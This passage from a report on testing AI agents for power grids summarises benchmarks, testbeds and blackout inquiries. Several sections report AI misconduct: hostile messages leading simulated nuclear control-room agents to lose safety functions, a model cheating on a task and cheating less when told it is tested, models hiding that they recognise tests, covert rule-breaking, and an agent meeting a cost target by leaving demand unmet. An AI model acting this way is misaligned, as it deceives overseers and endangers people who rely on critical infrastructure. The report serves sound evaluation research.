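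A single pass rate would also hide whether an agent's errors were harmless or dangerous. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate for business software that approves an agent at 95 per cent, sends it to human review between 80 and 95 per cent, and blocks it below 80. An agent that breached the voltage limit in one run out of twenty could pass such a gate. Singh and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which the weakest piece of necessary evidence limits the whole claim. A thousand good decisions in simulation could not then make up for missing evidence about how an inverter responds to a lost connection.

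An agent may have to go back to an earlier stage. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* proposes returning an agent to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increase or the data it receives changes. New smart meters on the solar line would change that data, so the agent would return to shadow mode even if it had made no mistakes.

A new model version raises the same problem, because an update that improves the model overall may still change how it handles one kind of request. The utility can keep a fixed set of past cases, including every failure, and rerun them after each update. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which deals mainly with robots, also compares an updated component with the old one in shadow mode. If the two differ too much, the new version does not become active automatically. The comparison works best as a prompt for review, since the new version may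 differ because it has stopped making an old mistake.

### Public testbeds in the United States

Few utilities could build every stage themselves. The US Department of Energy supports facilities that could provide some of them.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California runs Mjölnir, an AI testbed announced in April 2026 in the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Users upload an AI model and subject it to simulated attacks to estimate how likely it is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how it performs when something else has failed. The facility is open to utilities, grid operators, suppliers, research institutions and other qualified organisations. It could, for example, compare two models that forecast solar output and show which one an attacker could mislead more easily.

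Stormbreaker, which followed in July, extends Mjölnir to language models and agents in power systems and OT. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. In configuration transfer, testers change one or more parts of the set-up, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect. In limit discovery, they make a scenario harder until the agent fails. They might remove the solar agent's access to smart meters in one experiment, and in another raise the starting voltage step by step from 1.035 towards 1.05. The developers chose not to set a single pass mark, so a utility would still have to decide which failures it could accept. Utilities, suppliers, laboratories and other organisations can ask to take part through the department's AI-FORTS programme, which funds work on AI and energy security.

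Idaho National Laboratory can offer a physical test grid that operates at up to 138 kilovolts. *Test bed to bolster grid resiliency and security* (Himmelstein, 2022) reports that the grid includes up to 32 miles of distribution line that engineers can rearrange. On such a line, the solar agent could cause a real voltage rise without affecting any customers, which would be a useful step between hardware-in-the-loop testing and the live network. The laboratory also has a voluntary programme for utilities, suppliers and regulators, called Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR). *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) reports that many suppliers at the programme's first workshop admitted they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products. In August 2025, working groups had yet to develop the test procedures.

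Neither of the department's testbed announcements mentions publishing results. Huffman promises a transparent method for TAIGR but gives no findings about any AI system. Idaho National Laboratory does publish results for other grid equipment. Its *INL leads testing of next-generation power lines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the laboratory opened a public website with more than 50 evaluations of new power-line conductors. A similar record for AI agents would let a small utility compare products without relying only on the suppliers' own tests.

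## What have tests of agents in simulated infrastructure shown?

The government testbeds have not yet published results, so most of the evidence about agents comes from researchers who built their own simulations. Nearly all of these simulate power grids, and one simulates a nuclear control room. Recent language models complete short, well-specified grid studies with few errors if they can use calculation software. They do worse when they have to search through many possibilities, and hostile messages can lead them to make a simulated plant unsafe.

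### Why testers hide the evaluator

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) scores an agent's answer by putting it into the equations for the circuit and checking the results against the operating limits. The scoring program, called an evaluator, ignores the agent's explanation. If a second language model graded the explanation instead, a persuasive one might win approval for a protection relay setting that disconnects the wrong line. Testers also cannot simply compare the agent's setting with a stored answer, because several settings may be acceptable.

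The evaluator also has to be out of the agent's reach. An agent that can open files might find the answers, or run its solution through the scoring program until it passed. Telling the agent not to look doesn't prevent this, so Trashchenkov removes the answers and the scoring code from the folder where the agent works. A generator also creates new cases from a secret starting number, so no model can have seen them in training. Some risk remains because the scoring code is still on the same computer, where the agent could find it by searching. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and hiding the evaluator doesn't prevent that.

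The benchmark has 41 kinds of task, from calculating short-circuit currents to scheduling batteries. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, produced acceptable solutions to 40 of the 41 published cases and to all 41 new ones. But the networks have only a few buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), and the agent tried each case once.

Results also depended on the software around the model. The open model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 out of 1 in one agent program and 0.44 in another. A utility therefore can't assume that a model's good score applies to every product that uses that model.

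A hidden evaluator can be wrong too. In one case, three agents independently identified the same faulty section of line, and the evaluator marked all three wrong. Trashchenkov found that the agents were right and the evaluator had misread one of the fault indicators. The benchmark's own solution had passed every check because it shared the evaluator's faulty code. Trashchenkov now treats a failure shared by every agent as a reason to inspect the test, though the agents may still be at fault, as in a storage-scheduling task that all three got wrong in the same way.

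### Searching for dangerous double outages

Grid operators normally run a network so it can survive the loss of any one line or generator. Planning for two simultaneous losses is harder because there are so many possible pairs. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could find the most dangerous pairs on a standard 39-bus research grid, whose 46 lines and transformers form 1,035 pairs.

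The agent may check only 80 pairs with an exact calculation, but it can use two quick ranking tools to choose them. One prioritizes pairs whose lines already carry heavy loads, and the other estimates how power would shift after the outage. The agent then submits the 20 pairs it considers worst. It can also propose changes to the generators' output to make those outages less harmful.

The hidden evaluator calculates all 1,035 outage pairs and compares the agent's list with the actual 20 worst. A pair counts only if the agent checked it and submitted it, which excludes lucky guesses. Mylonas and colleagues ran four language models and several simple scripts on eight versions of the grid, each with slightly different demand and generation.

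| Method | Worst 20 pairs found, on average | Severity of the worst pair checked, as a share of the true worst |
|---|---|---|
| Script: most heavily loaded lines | 10.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 96% |
| Script: mixture of rankings | 4.5 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.6 | 90% |
| Script: estimated power shifts | 1.6 | 90% |
| Script: random choice | 1.6 | 93% |
| Command-R-35B | 0.4 | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.3 | 83% |

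The best script checked the first 80 pairs in the ranking by load. GPT-5.5 had the same ranking among its tools, so it could have matched the script by checking the same pairs. Qwen3.5's results are identical to those of the script that used the other ranking, which suggests that it worked down that list. The last column is a weaker measure of skill, since even a random choice of 80 pairs usually included one almost as severe as the worst.

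None of the language models tried to reduce the danger by changing the generators' output. A script that did so lowered the average severity of the worst 20 outages by about 8 per cent.

The test does not show that scripts are better at this work in general. GPT-5.5's results varied widely, averaging six pairs with a standard deviation of about four, and eight versions of one grid are a small sample. The simulation calculates whether lines overload but ignores voltage, so it could not detect the danger on the solar line described earlier. The agents also always received correct grid data, whereas Xia tested agents with wrong cable records.

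### Repairing a grid with and without tools

The July 2026 smart-grid tutorial by Rojas and colleagues includes a test of GridDebugAgent, which tries to bring a faulty network back within its limits. The test has 39 cases, 13 on each of three grids with 14, 30 and 57 buses. Most involve a problem such as a line outage or an overload.

GridDebugAgent can inspect the network, change generator output, switch lines or cut customers' demand. It then recalculates the power flows and tries again if any limits are still broken. For comparison, testers had the same model propose a repair in a single step, without calculation tools. In both versions, they judged success by recalculating the network rather than relying on the agent's claim to have fixed the problem.

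| Grid | Repaired with tools | Repaired without tools |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| All cases | 17 of 39 (44%) | 3 of 39 (8%) |

With tools, the agent also reduced the total number of broken limits from 497 to 237, so some of its failed repairs still helped. Without tools, the total fell only to 475.

GridDebugAgent could take up to 50 steps, while the version without tools had one attempt, so part of the improvement may come from being able to try again rather than from the tools. The results also don't show how much demand the agent cut, and a repair that left a district without power could score as well as one that adjusted a generator.

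The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Newer models would probably repair more cases, but they still need calculation software. When Rojas and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to work out the flows on a 118-bus grid without a solver, its average error was 99 megawatts per line. With a solver, the error was about 0.003 megawatts.

Newer AI models did very well at a narrower repair in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026). Agents had to correct a computer model of a solar plant whose control settings made its output swing violently after a disturbance. The plant model failed all eight standard tests at the start. An agent could change four settings and had five attempts.

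Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, usually with one change. The smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine. However, all the runs used the same faulty plant. The agents could change only the four settings causing the trouble, so they did not have to find the fault among the plant's many other settings, as an engineer often must.

### Newer models on larger grids

Real transmission grids have thousands of buses. In July 2026, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and the University of Sarajevo tested agents on grids of 100 to 100,000 buses (Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles, 2026, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*). They set tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on the number of steps required. One easy task was to find every bus that could supply a new 100-megawatt customer. At the third level, the agent had to connect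 a customer and test what would happen if each nearby component failed.

GPT-5.4 completed the two easiest levels in every attempt on the 100-bus and 1,000-bus grids. No agent produced a result at level three or above. At those levels, GPT-5.4 spent its effort exploring the grid and working out which failures to consider, and never sent one to the solver. On the larger grids, the agents failed even easy tasks because the software around the models ran slowly and passed them more data than they could take in.

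By November the team had improved the software and tried four models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a 10,000-bus grid. In *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026), each model did three tasks ten times each: simulate a short circuit at one bus, simulate short circuits at four buses, and add a large customer before simulating a short circuit at the same bus.

The agents issued the right commands in all 120 sessions, and the results matched those of engineers using the same software. The agents' verdicts were also correct, even when the highest voltage exceeded its limit of 1.10 by only 0.0004. This was a large improvement on the July test, but the tasks were simple. The instructions specified the buses, the time of the short circuit and the limits to check, so the agents had little to plan. Both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro, which suggests that better software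 accounts for some of the improvement.

Two of the written reports still contained a serious mistake. The new customer lowered the voltage at its bus by 0.159, from 1.096 to 0.937. GLM-5.3 took its starting value from a different bus and reported a fall of 0.026, about a sixth of the actual fall. An automatic check that compared the reports with the calculation log did not catch the error, because each voltage was correct for some bus. Someone planning the connection could have concluded that the customer would hardly affect the voltage.

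### Hostile messages in a simulated control room

Unlike the grid tests described so far, *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks, in the form of hostile messages sent to five agents in a simulated nuclear control room. One agent commands the team, two control the reactor and turbine, one carries out minor work in the field, and one gives independent safety advice. The same language model plays all five roles. High-impact actions need approval from a simple program that stands in for a human supervisor.

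The simulator tracks six critical safety functions:

- control of the nuclear reaction
- removal of heat from the core
- a working route for that heat to leave the plant
- an intact cooling circuit
- an intact containment building
- control of radioactivity

It marks each function as intact, degraded or lost, and a run ends as soon as one function is lost. It does not use a language model to judge the outcome.

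In the main comparison, Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models.

| Model | Attacks after which a safety function was lost |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 149 (8.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 of 149 (11.4%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17 of 149 (11.4%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 of 149 (12.1%) |

The simulator also logs functions that are degraded but not lost, but Lee and colleagues give no rate for these. Such a rate would be hard to interpret because many runs begin with a small coolant leak that degrades one function even without an attack.

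The replay probably underestimates the danger. Recorded messages cannot change in response to what the agents do, and Lee and colleagues kept only attacks with at least three messages, which would leave out the quickest successes. In a larger experiment where the attacker could adapt, GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 24 per cent of 574 sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38 per cent. Haiku was the safest model in the replay but the less safe of the two here, so a utility should not choose a model on either result alone.

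No recorded attack defeated all four models, though 50 of the 149 defeated at least one. Lee and colleagues suggest that a mixed panel of models could therefore be safer if every model had to approve an action. But chance would produce much the same pattern. If the models failed independently at the rates in the table, about 55 attacks would defeat at least one of them, and almost certainly none would defeat all four. Each model also faced each attack only once, so some failures might not happen again.

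Adding safeguards did not help every model. In one configuration, adding the safety adviser reduced GPT-5.4 mini's losses from 15 of 72 sessions to 1, while Haiku's losses rose from 24 to 31. The improvement for GPT-5.4 mini is probably not due to chance, but the rise for Haiku could be. The adviser is also a language model, and Haiku's adviser approved many hostile requests that GPT-5.4 mini's rejected. The repeat tests after a change of model should therefore cover the safeguards too.

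These percentages do not measure the risk at a real nuclear plant. The simulator describes the plant in text, with 14 measurements such as pressure and temperature that follow simple rules. The models were also fairly small, and at least one has been overtaken by Claude Haiku 5.5, which Xia used in later tests.

### Faults that a written exam would have missed

A question-and-answer test could check whether a model can identify the most dangerous outage, but not whether it can complete a study. In the double-outage test, Command-R-35B checked an average of 2.6 of the 20 worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of the eight runs. Mistral-Nemo-12B always submitted a report but stopped after an average of 28 of its 80 permitted checks.

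Other faults appear only when an agent tries to correct itself. In the July test by Tsybina and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked to add a customer that needed both ordinary power and reactive power, which supports voltage but does no useful work. It left out the reactive power in half its attempts. It noticed the mistake and ran the study again, but the software treated the new request as the same and returned the old results.

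A model can also understand a problem without being able to operate the software. In a second task, Zhang and colleagues asked agents to rank ten short circuits, simulate the worst three and test possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the task in all ten runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in seven, and a small Qwen model in none. Haiku and Qwen failed mainly because they could not get the simulation program to run properly. Haiku might have done better on an exam that asked only which short circuits were severe.

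Recalculating an agent's work can also show that it scored well by leaving part of the task undone. Rojas and colleagues asked models to schedule the charging of electric cars at the lowest cost. Without a solver, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced schedules that cost an average of $63 a day, compared with $101 for the solver's. The model's schedules cost less because they left 265 kilowatt-hours of the drivers' requests unmet each day, compared with 28 for the solver's.

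## When does the simulated system differ from the real one?

The agents described so far worked on simulated networks, so their scores apply to a real network only to the extent that it behaves like the simulation. Engineers found large differences between simulated and real networks long before anyone connected an AI agent to a grid. The best evidence comes from investigations of real disturbances, where measurements show what the equipment did.

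### Solar plants in Texas and California

On 9 May 2021 a short circuit occurred on the Texas grid, and protection equipment isolated it normally. Solar plants should keep running through a brief disturbance like this, but the grid lost more than 1,100 megawatts of solar output, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces. The affected plants were up to 200 miles from the fault. NERC's *May June 2021 Odessa Disturbance* calls it the first widespread loss of solar output in a Texas disturbance, after several similar events in California. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada.

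In two of the Californian events, in August 2016 and October 2017, some solar plants briefly stopped feeding current into the grid, the opposite of what grid operators want during a disturbance. Analyses traced part of the problem to the computer models behind the western grid's planning and operating rules. In many cases, these models did not reflect how solar plants behaved, and they made the grid look safer than it was.

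A sandbox built on those models would contain the same error. Suppose an agent must decide how much reserve generation to keep running on a sunny afternoon. In the simulation, every solar plant keeps supplying power through a short circuit, so the agent keeps little in reserve and the evaluator marks its plan as safe. On the real grid, the short circuit cuts solar output by 1,100 megawatts and the reserve is too small. Repeating the test a thousand times would not expose the mistake, because every run would use the same plant models.

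### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, convened a 49-member panel for the official inquiry. ENTSO-E's media briefing on the inquiry, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes how rising voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further. Three groups of wind and solar plants with about 2,000 megawatts of output disconnected within 20 seconds.

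The panel found gaps similar to the American ones. Many protection settings did not follow the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Some conventional generators also did not follow the rules on how much they should help control the voltage. A simulation built on the assumption that every plant followed the rules would have misrepresented how these plants behaved.

Unlike the Californian analyses, however, the briefing does not report that planning models failed to reproduce the event. It lists modelling among the subjects of its recommendations on oscillations (repeated swings in power and voltage) but does not say what was wrong with the existing models. The Spanish evidence therefore shows that equipment did not meet its requirements, but not that it differed from the grid operator's models.

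### How a simulation goes wrong

Most simulators leave out some physics to run faster. Grid studies often use DC power flow, which calculates how much power each line carries but ignores voltage. This is good enough for many overload studies, but the danger in Spain's 2025 blackout was high voltage. ENTSO-E lists lightly loaded lines among the causes, because a long line tends to raise the voltage when it carries little power. An agent using only DC power flow would have found plenty of spare capacity on the lines and missed the voltage problem.

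Other simulators calculate the voltage, but only for the settled conditions before and after a change. Xia's solar tests work this way. They can show that a voltage ends up too high, but not a cascade in which one plant's disconnection triggers the next a second later.

Equipment records can be wrong because someone forgot to record a changed relay setting, or entered the manufacturer's default because nobody knew the real value. Such an error may have no effect for years, until a disturbance reaches the setting.

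Some devices are missing from the model. In Spain, ENTSO-E could only estimate how much generation disconnected from units smaller than one megawatt, such as household solar panels. When a home's panels stop, the home draws its power from the grid instead, so more power has to flow from the transmission network into the local one. A simulator that treats a town as a single block of demand doesn't model the panels separately, so it can't simulate them disconnecting.

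Delays matter when events move quickly. Spanish operators control the voltage partly with shunt reactors, large coils that lower it, which they connect by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators could not connect the rest in time. In a simulation where a reactor connects as soon as an agent requests it, the request might have stopped the voltage from rising.

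The people in a control room are also hard to simulate. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American electricity research institute, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control in Spain that morning. Automatic analysis tools often run every five or ten minutes, and EPRI notes that rapid switching can outpace them. An agent in that control room might have based its advice on a network that the operators had since rearranged. The nuclear control-room test by Lee and colleagues, in contrast, used a simple program in place of the human supervisor. (Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review. They own power plants, so they have an interest in how others explain the blackout.)

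Finally, a simulation may never have been run under the conditions that matter. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes that day's blackout as the first on the continental European grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage. Automatic defence plans disconnected customers, as designed, but could not stop it. Test cases drawn from earlier European blackouts would not have included one like it. EPRI writes that before the blackout, voltages in Spain had repeatedly exceeded their limits, and overvoltage protection had often disconnected generators and customers. Testers who collect only major failures would overlook such warnings.

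Even an accurate model goes out of date, a problem engineers call drift. In Spain, a large generator became unavailable the night before the blackout and nobody had replaced it by the next day, so a study completed the previous afternoon could have included a machine that was not running. Changes over months are harder to notice. On the solar line, a few households might install panels each month until the forecasts are wrong on every sunny day. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* that a digital twin needs continual validation and adaptation while it is in use.

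Chen and colleagues also point out that researchers usually judge the fast approximate models inside digital twins by their offline accuracy rather than by the decisions they lead to. An error of 0.005 in the predicted voltage makes no difference when the true value is 1.00, but when the true value is 1.052 and the limit is 1.05, it can make an unsafe request look safe. A model with a low average error can therefore still lead to unsafe decisions if its largest errors occur near the limit.

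### When the agent and its checker use the same evidence

A wrong model does more harm when the program that checks the agent also relies on it. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure when it happens on a grid. The agent proposes an action and the checking program approves it, but their agreement adds no assurance because both used the same faulty data or records.

Xia measured the effect by giving several checking programs the same 1,654 requests to raise the solar plants' export limits. The first program used the operator's own model of the line and standard tests for bad data. It rarely made a mistake with clean data, but when the data from the solar plants was corrupted, it approved 95 per cent of the 147 unsafe requests in that part of the study.

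The second program also read customers' smart meters at up to four places, bypassing the corrupted channel. It added the predicted rise to the measured voltage. If the result was within the limit, it tried part of the change before approving the rest. It approved 3.1 per cent of the unsafe requests.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved, corrupted data | Safe requests rejected, clean data |
|---|---|---|
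| Operator's model | 95% | 3% |
| Operator's model, 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Operator's model, 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Independent readings and a partial trial | 3.1% | 22% |

Rejecting 22 per cent of safe requests would be a serious drawback in daily use, but these requests were unusually hard, because all the safe ones brought the voltage to within 1 per cent of the limit. A version of the check without the partial trial rejected 56 per cent of the safe requests that came within a quarter of a per cent of the limit, but only 1 per cent of those that stayed at least three quarters of a per cent away. A utility with mostly routine requests would lose far less solar power to wrong rejections.

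Fresh readings from the corrupted channel hardly helped, and the program that relied on them still approved 94 per cent of unsafe requests. The program approved 8 per cent when it checked independent meter readings directly against the limit, but 32 per cent when Xia blended the same readings into the operator's overall estimate of conditions on the line, where the bad data largely outweighed them. Both of these methods were set to reject about the same share of safe requests.

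The figure of 3.1 per cent is not an upper bound. Xia later designed attacks against each check and found that an early version of the independent check approved 87 per cent of unsafe requests. It had seemed independent, but its prediction of the voltage rise still relied partly on the solar plants' data, which it shared with the system it was checking. After a correction, it approved 20 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the blended estimate.

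Honest mistakes in the records were less damaging but harder to eliminate. When the records listed a plant on the wrong phase, the operator's model approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests and the independent check approved 12 per cent. The meters helped less here because the utility uses the same records to decide which phase each meter is on. When a cable had more resistance than the records showed, the model approved 24 per cent and the independent check 10 per cent.

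In the tests with corrupted data but no misleading note, three Claude models with access to the meters faced 174 unsafe requests and caused no voltage violations, while a simple script that trusted the operator's model approved every unsafe request. The Claude models usually compared the estimate with the meters without being told to, but this check was not fully reliable. When a note said that verification was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read twelve meters and still approved an unsafe request, because all twelve were at the plants making the request rather than where the voltage would rise most.

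### Optimistic line ratings

A check can fail without an attacker. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a program that calculates the effect of each proposed command on a 14-bus grid before releasing it. The commands came from a random generator rather than a language model. In simulated attacks, the generator was set to choose an unsafe command 84 per cent of the time. In 500 such trials, it proposed 421 unsafe commands and the program released none.

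Rafy cautions that this perfect score shows only that the program followed its own rules, because the same grid model determined which commands counted as unsafe and which ones the program would block. In a second experiment, Rafy changed the grid used for scoring but left the program's model the same. Either customers' demand was up to a given percentage above or below the measurements, or every line could carry less than its recorded rating.

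| Size of the error | Unsafe commands accepted: wrong demand | Unsafe commands accepted: ratings too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

If a line is recorded as able to carry 100 megawatts and its real limit is 80, the program will approve a command that puts 90 on it. Errors in demand did less harm because some measurements were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out, while the ratings were all wrong in the same direction. The program also rejected no safe commands in these trials, so operators would have had no odd refusals to make them suspicious.

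The 30 per cent figure is not an estimate for a real utility, because Rafy had to invent the line ratings (the standard 14-bus grid has none that suit such a test) and the calculation ignores voltage. The more useful result is that a consistent error in one kind of record did about five times as much damage as scattered errors of the same size in another.

### What these results mean for sandbox tests

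Xia and Rafy mainly studied runtime checks, but the central finding also applies to sandbox tests, because an evaluator built from the operator's records cannot find errors in those records. Trashchenkov hid the evaluator so that agents could not cheat, but hiding it does not make its data independent. A utility whose agent gets a perfect sandbox score should ask where the evaluator's line ratings, relay settings and phase labels came from. If they came from the same database that supplied the agent's data, the score measures reasoning and tool use but gives little evidence of how the agent would handle a wrong record.

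The Claude models caught the corrupted data because they could read independent meters. If a utility tests an agent with those meters and then connects it to a live system without them, the good test result no longer applies to the deployed agent.

The percentages should not be generalized beyond the experiments. Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit and made about half of them unsafe, and Rafy's random source proposed mostly unsafe commands when under attack. Neither study shows that an agent with a perfect sandbox record will make a dangerous mistake in 3, 30 or 95 per cent of cases.

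Adding smart meters helps on a live line because they measure the real voltage. In a sandbox, the simulator produces every meter reading, so even a thousand simulated meters would add no information about the real line. Engineers have to bring in independent evidence earlier, when they build the model and compare it with the installation.

### Remedies and their limits

Engineers can test a simulation by replaying a past event. They start from the recorded conditions, apply the same fault and compare the results with the measurements. A model of the Texas grid in which every solar plant kept running would fail this test on the May 2021 disturbance. The method requires good recordings, which even major events may lack. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain had too few high-speed sensors for investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the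 blackout.

A successful replay of a past event is also limited evidence that a model is accurate, because engineers can adjust the model until it reproduces that event and still have it wrong for the next. Reproducing the general mechanism is easier than reproducing the measurements. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) recreates the mechanism on a simulated 2,000-bus grid, and its method identifies the event that starts the cascade. But the researchers validated the method against more detailed simulations, so the result supports their explanation of the blackout but doesn't show that a model of the Spanish grid would have predicted it.

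The same paper sensibly handles missing records by calculating with a range instead of a single guess. If nobody knows whether a relay disconnects a plant at 1.10 or 1.15 times the normal voltage, testers can run the agent's plan with both values. A plan that is safe only at 1.15 should wait until someone has read the setting on the relay itself. With hundreds of uncertain settings, though, the ranges may become so wide that almost every plan fails.

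Independent measurements can narrow those ranges. Before building the sandbox, a utility could compare its model with smart-meter readings from several seasons, or send a technician to check the most important relays. When Xia reduced the meters' fixed error from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, the independent check without its partial trial went from approving 4.0 per cent of unsafe requests to 1.4 per cent, and from rejecting 36 per cent of safe ones to 9 per cent. Increasing the number of meters from one to sixteen cut unsafe approvals from 19 to 0.2 per cent but raised the rejection of safe requests from 11 to 37 per cent, because an error in any extra meter could also block a request.

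Planting wrong records in the sandbox, as Xia did, shows whether an agent notices a contradiction and asks for help. It doesn't show how often the real records are wrong, and testers will mostly plant the kinds of error they already know about. Testers could make the sandbox more realistic by surveying a sample of real sites first. If the survey finds that one phase label in twenty is wrong, the sandbox should contain errors at about that rate, along with a separate set of harder cases.

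Once the agent is connected to the live line, small trials provide evidence that no simulation can. But the operator needs that evidence most close to the limit, where only a small change is safe and measurement noise can hide its effect. In one of Xia's experiments, the check passed 135 plans after a trial of a quarter of the change, and 44 of them were unsafe. After a trial of half the change, it passed 119 plans, and one was unsafe.

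A small trial also reveals little about equipment that reacts suddenly. In the earlier solar example, the half-size trial raised the voltage only to 1.043, so it would not reveal a forgotten relay on the line that disconnects a plant at 1.048.

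## Does an agent behave the same way when it is being tested?

Even if a utility's sandbox matched the real solar line exactly, an agent that made no mistakes in the sandbox could still make them in live operation. The agent might recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Its behaviour might also change for more ordinary reasons, such as chance or an update from the supplier.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. If an agent detects that it is in a sandbox but takes the same care with every command as it would outside one, the test result still applies to live operation.

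The problem mainly affects agents built on language models. A reinforcement-learning controller like those at the Fadhili gas plant receives only measurements and cannot recognize that it is being tested, although it may behave differently in operation if the real sensors are noisier than the simulated ones.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers usually show a model the record of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from the UK government's AI Security Institute, did this with 12 models and 746 records of chats and coding sessions. Given one test record and one real one, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time. The two weakest would do so 76 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The newest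 model from each of three large American companies did better than its predecessors. But small differences between models mean little, because the scores also depended on the wording of the question and on which model had written the real conversations.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found an even sharper contrast when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. In each of six groups of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. A sandbox that sends an agent hundreds of similar export requests, half of them unsafe, may be just as easy to recognise.

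Models often recognise that they are being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing by the think tank IAPS, cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 per cent and 11 per cent. A fall in how often models mention being tested is therefore hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, saw GPT-5.6 Sol mention that it was in a safety test in 16 per cent of samples, against 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or only mentioned fewer of those it recognised.

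Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence on how testing changes an agent's behaviour is mixed, and agents do not always look safer in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real tasks at OpenAI. The agents had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in real use.

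Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for did. A correct description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one, and the gap between the two was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, testers might disable a meter to see whether the solar agent stops and calls an operator. An agent that takes this for a test of persistence might look for a way around the missing reading and fail, although it would have called the operator on a real line.

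*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November that found the more worrying kind of change, in which an agent behaves better when told it is being tested. On a task that it could complete by cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a few days and used one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because a sentence that mentions agent behaviour also hints at what the test is for.

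Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning to find out whether recognising a test changes their behaviour. Covert rule-breaking increased when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such remarks, according to the published talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The edits did not account for all of the covert behaviour, so recognising the test was only part of the cause.

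Other results suggest a weaker effect. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic says that the model's internal states largely distinguish tests from real use but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. A utility therefore can't use a high recognition score to work out how much to discount a test result. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

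Developers do not always publish how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour, which a utility would need to know. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of its audit records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

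### When an agent takes a real system for a simulation

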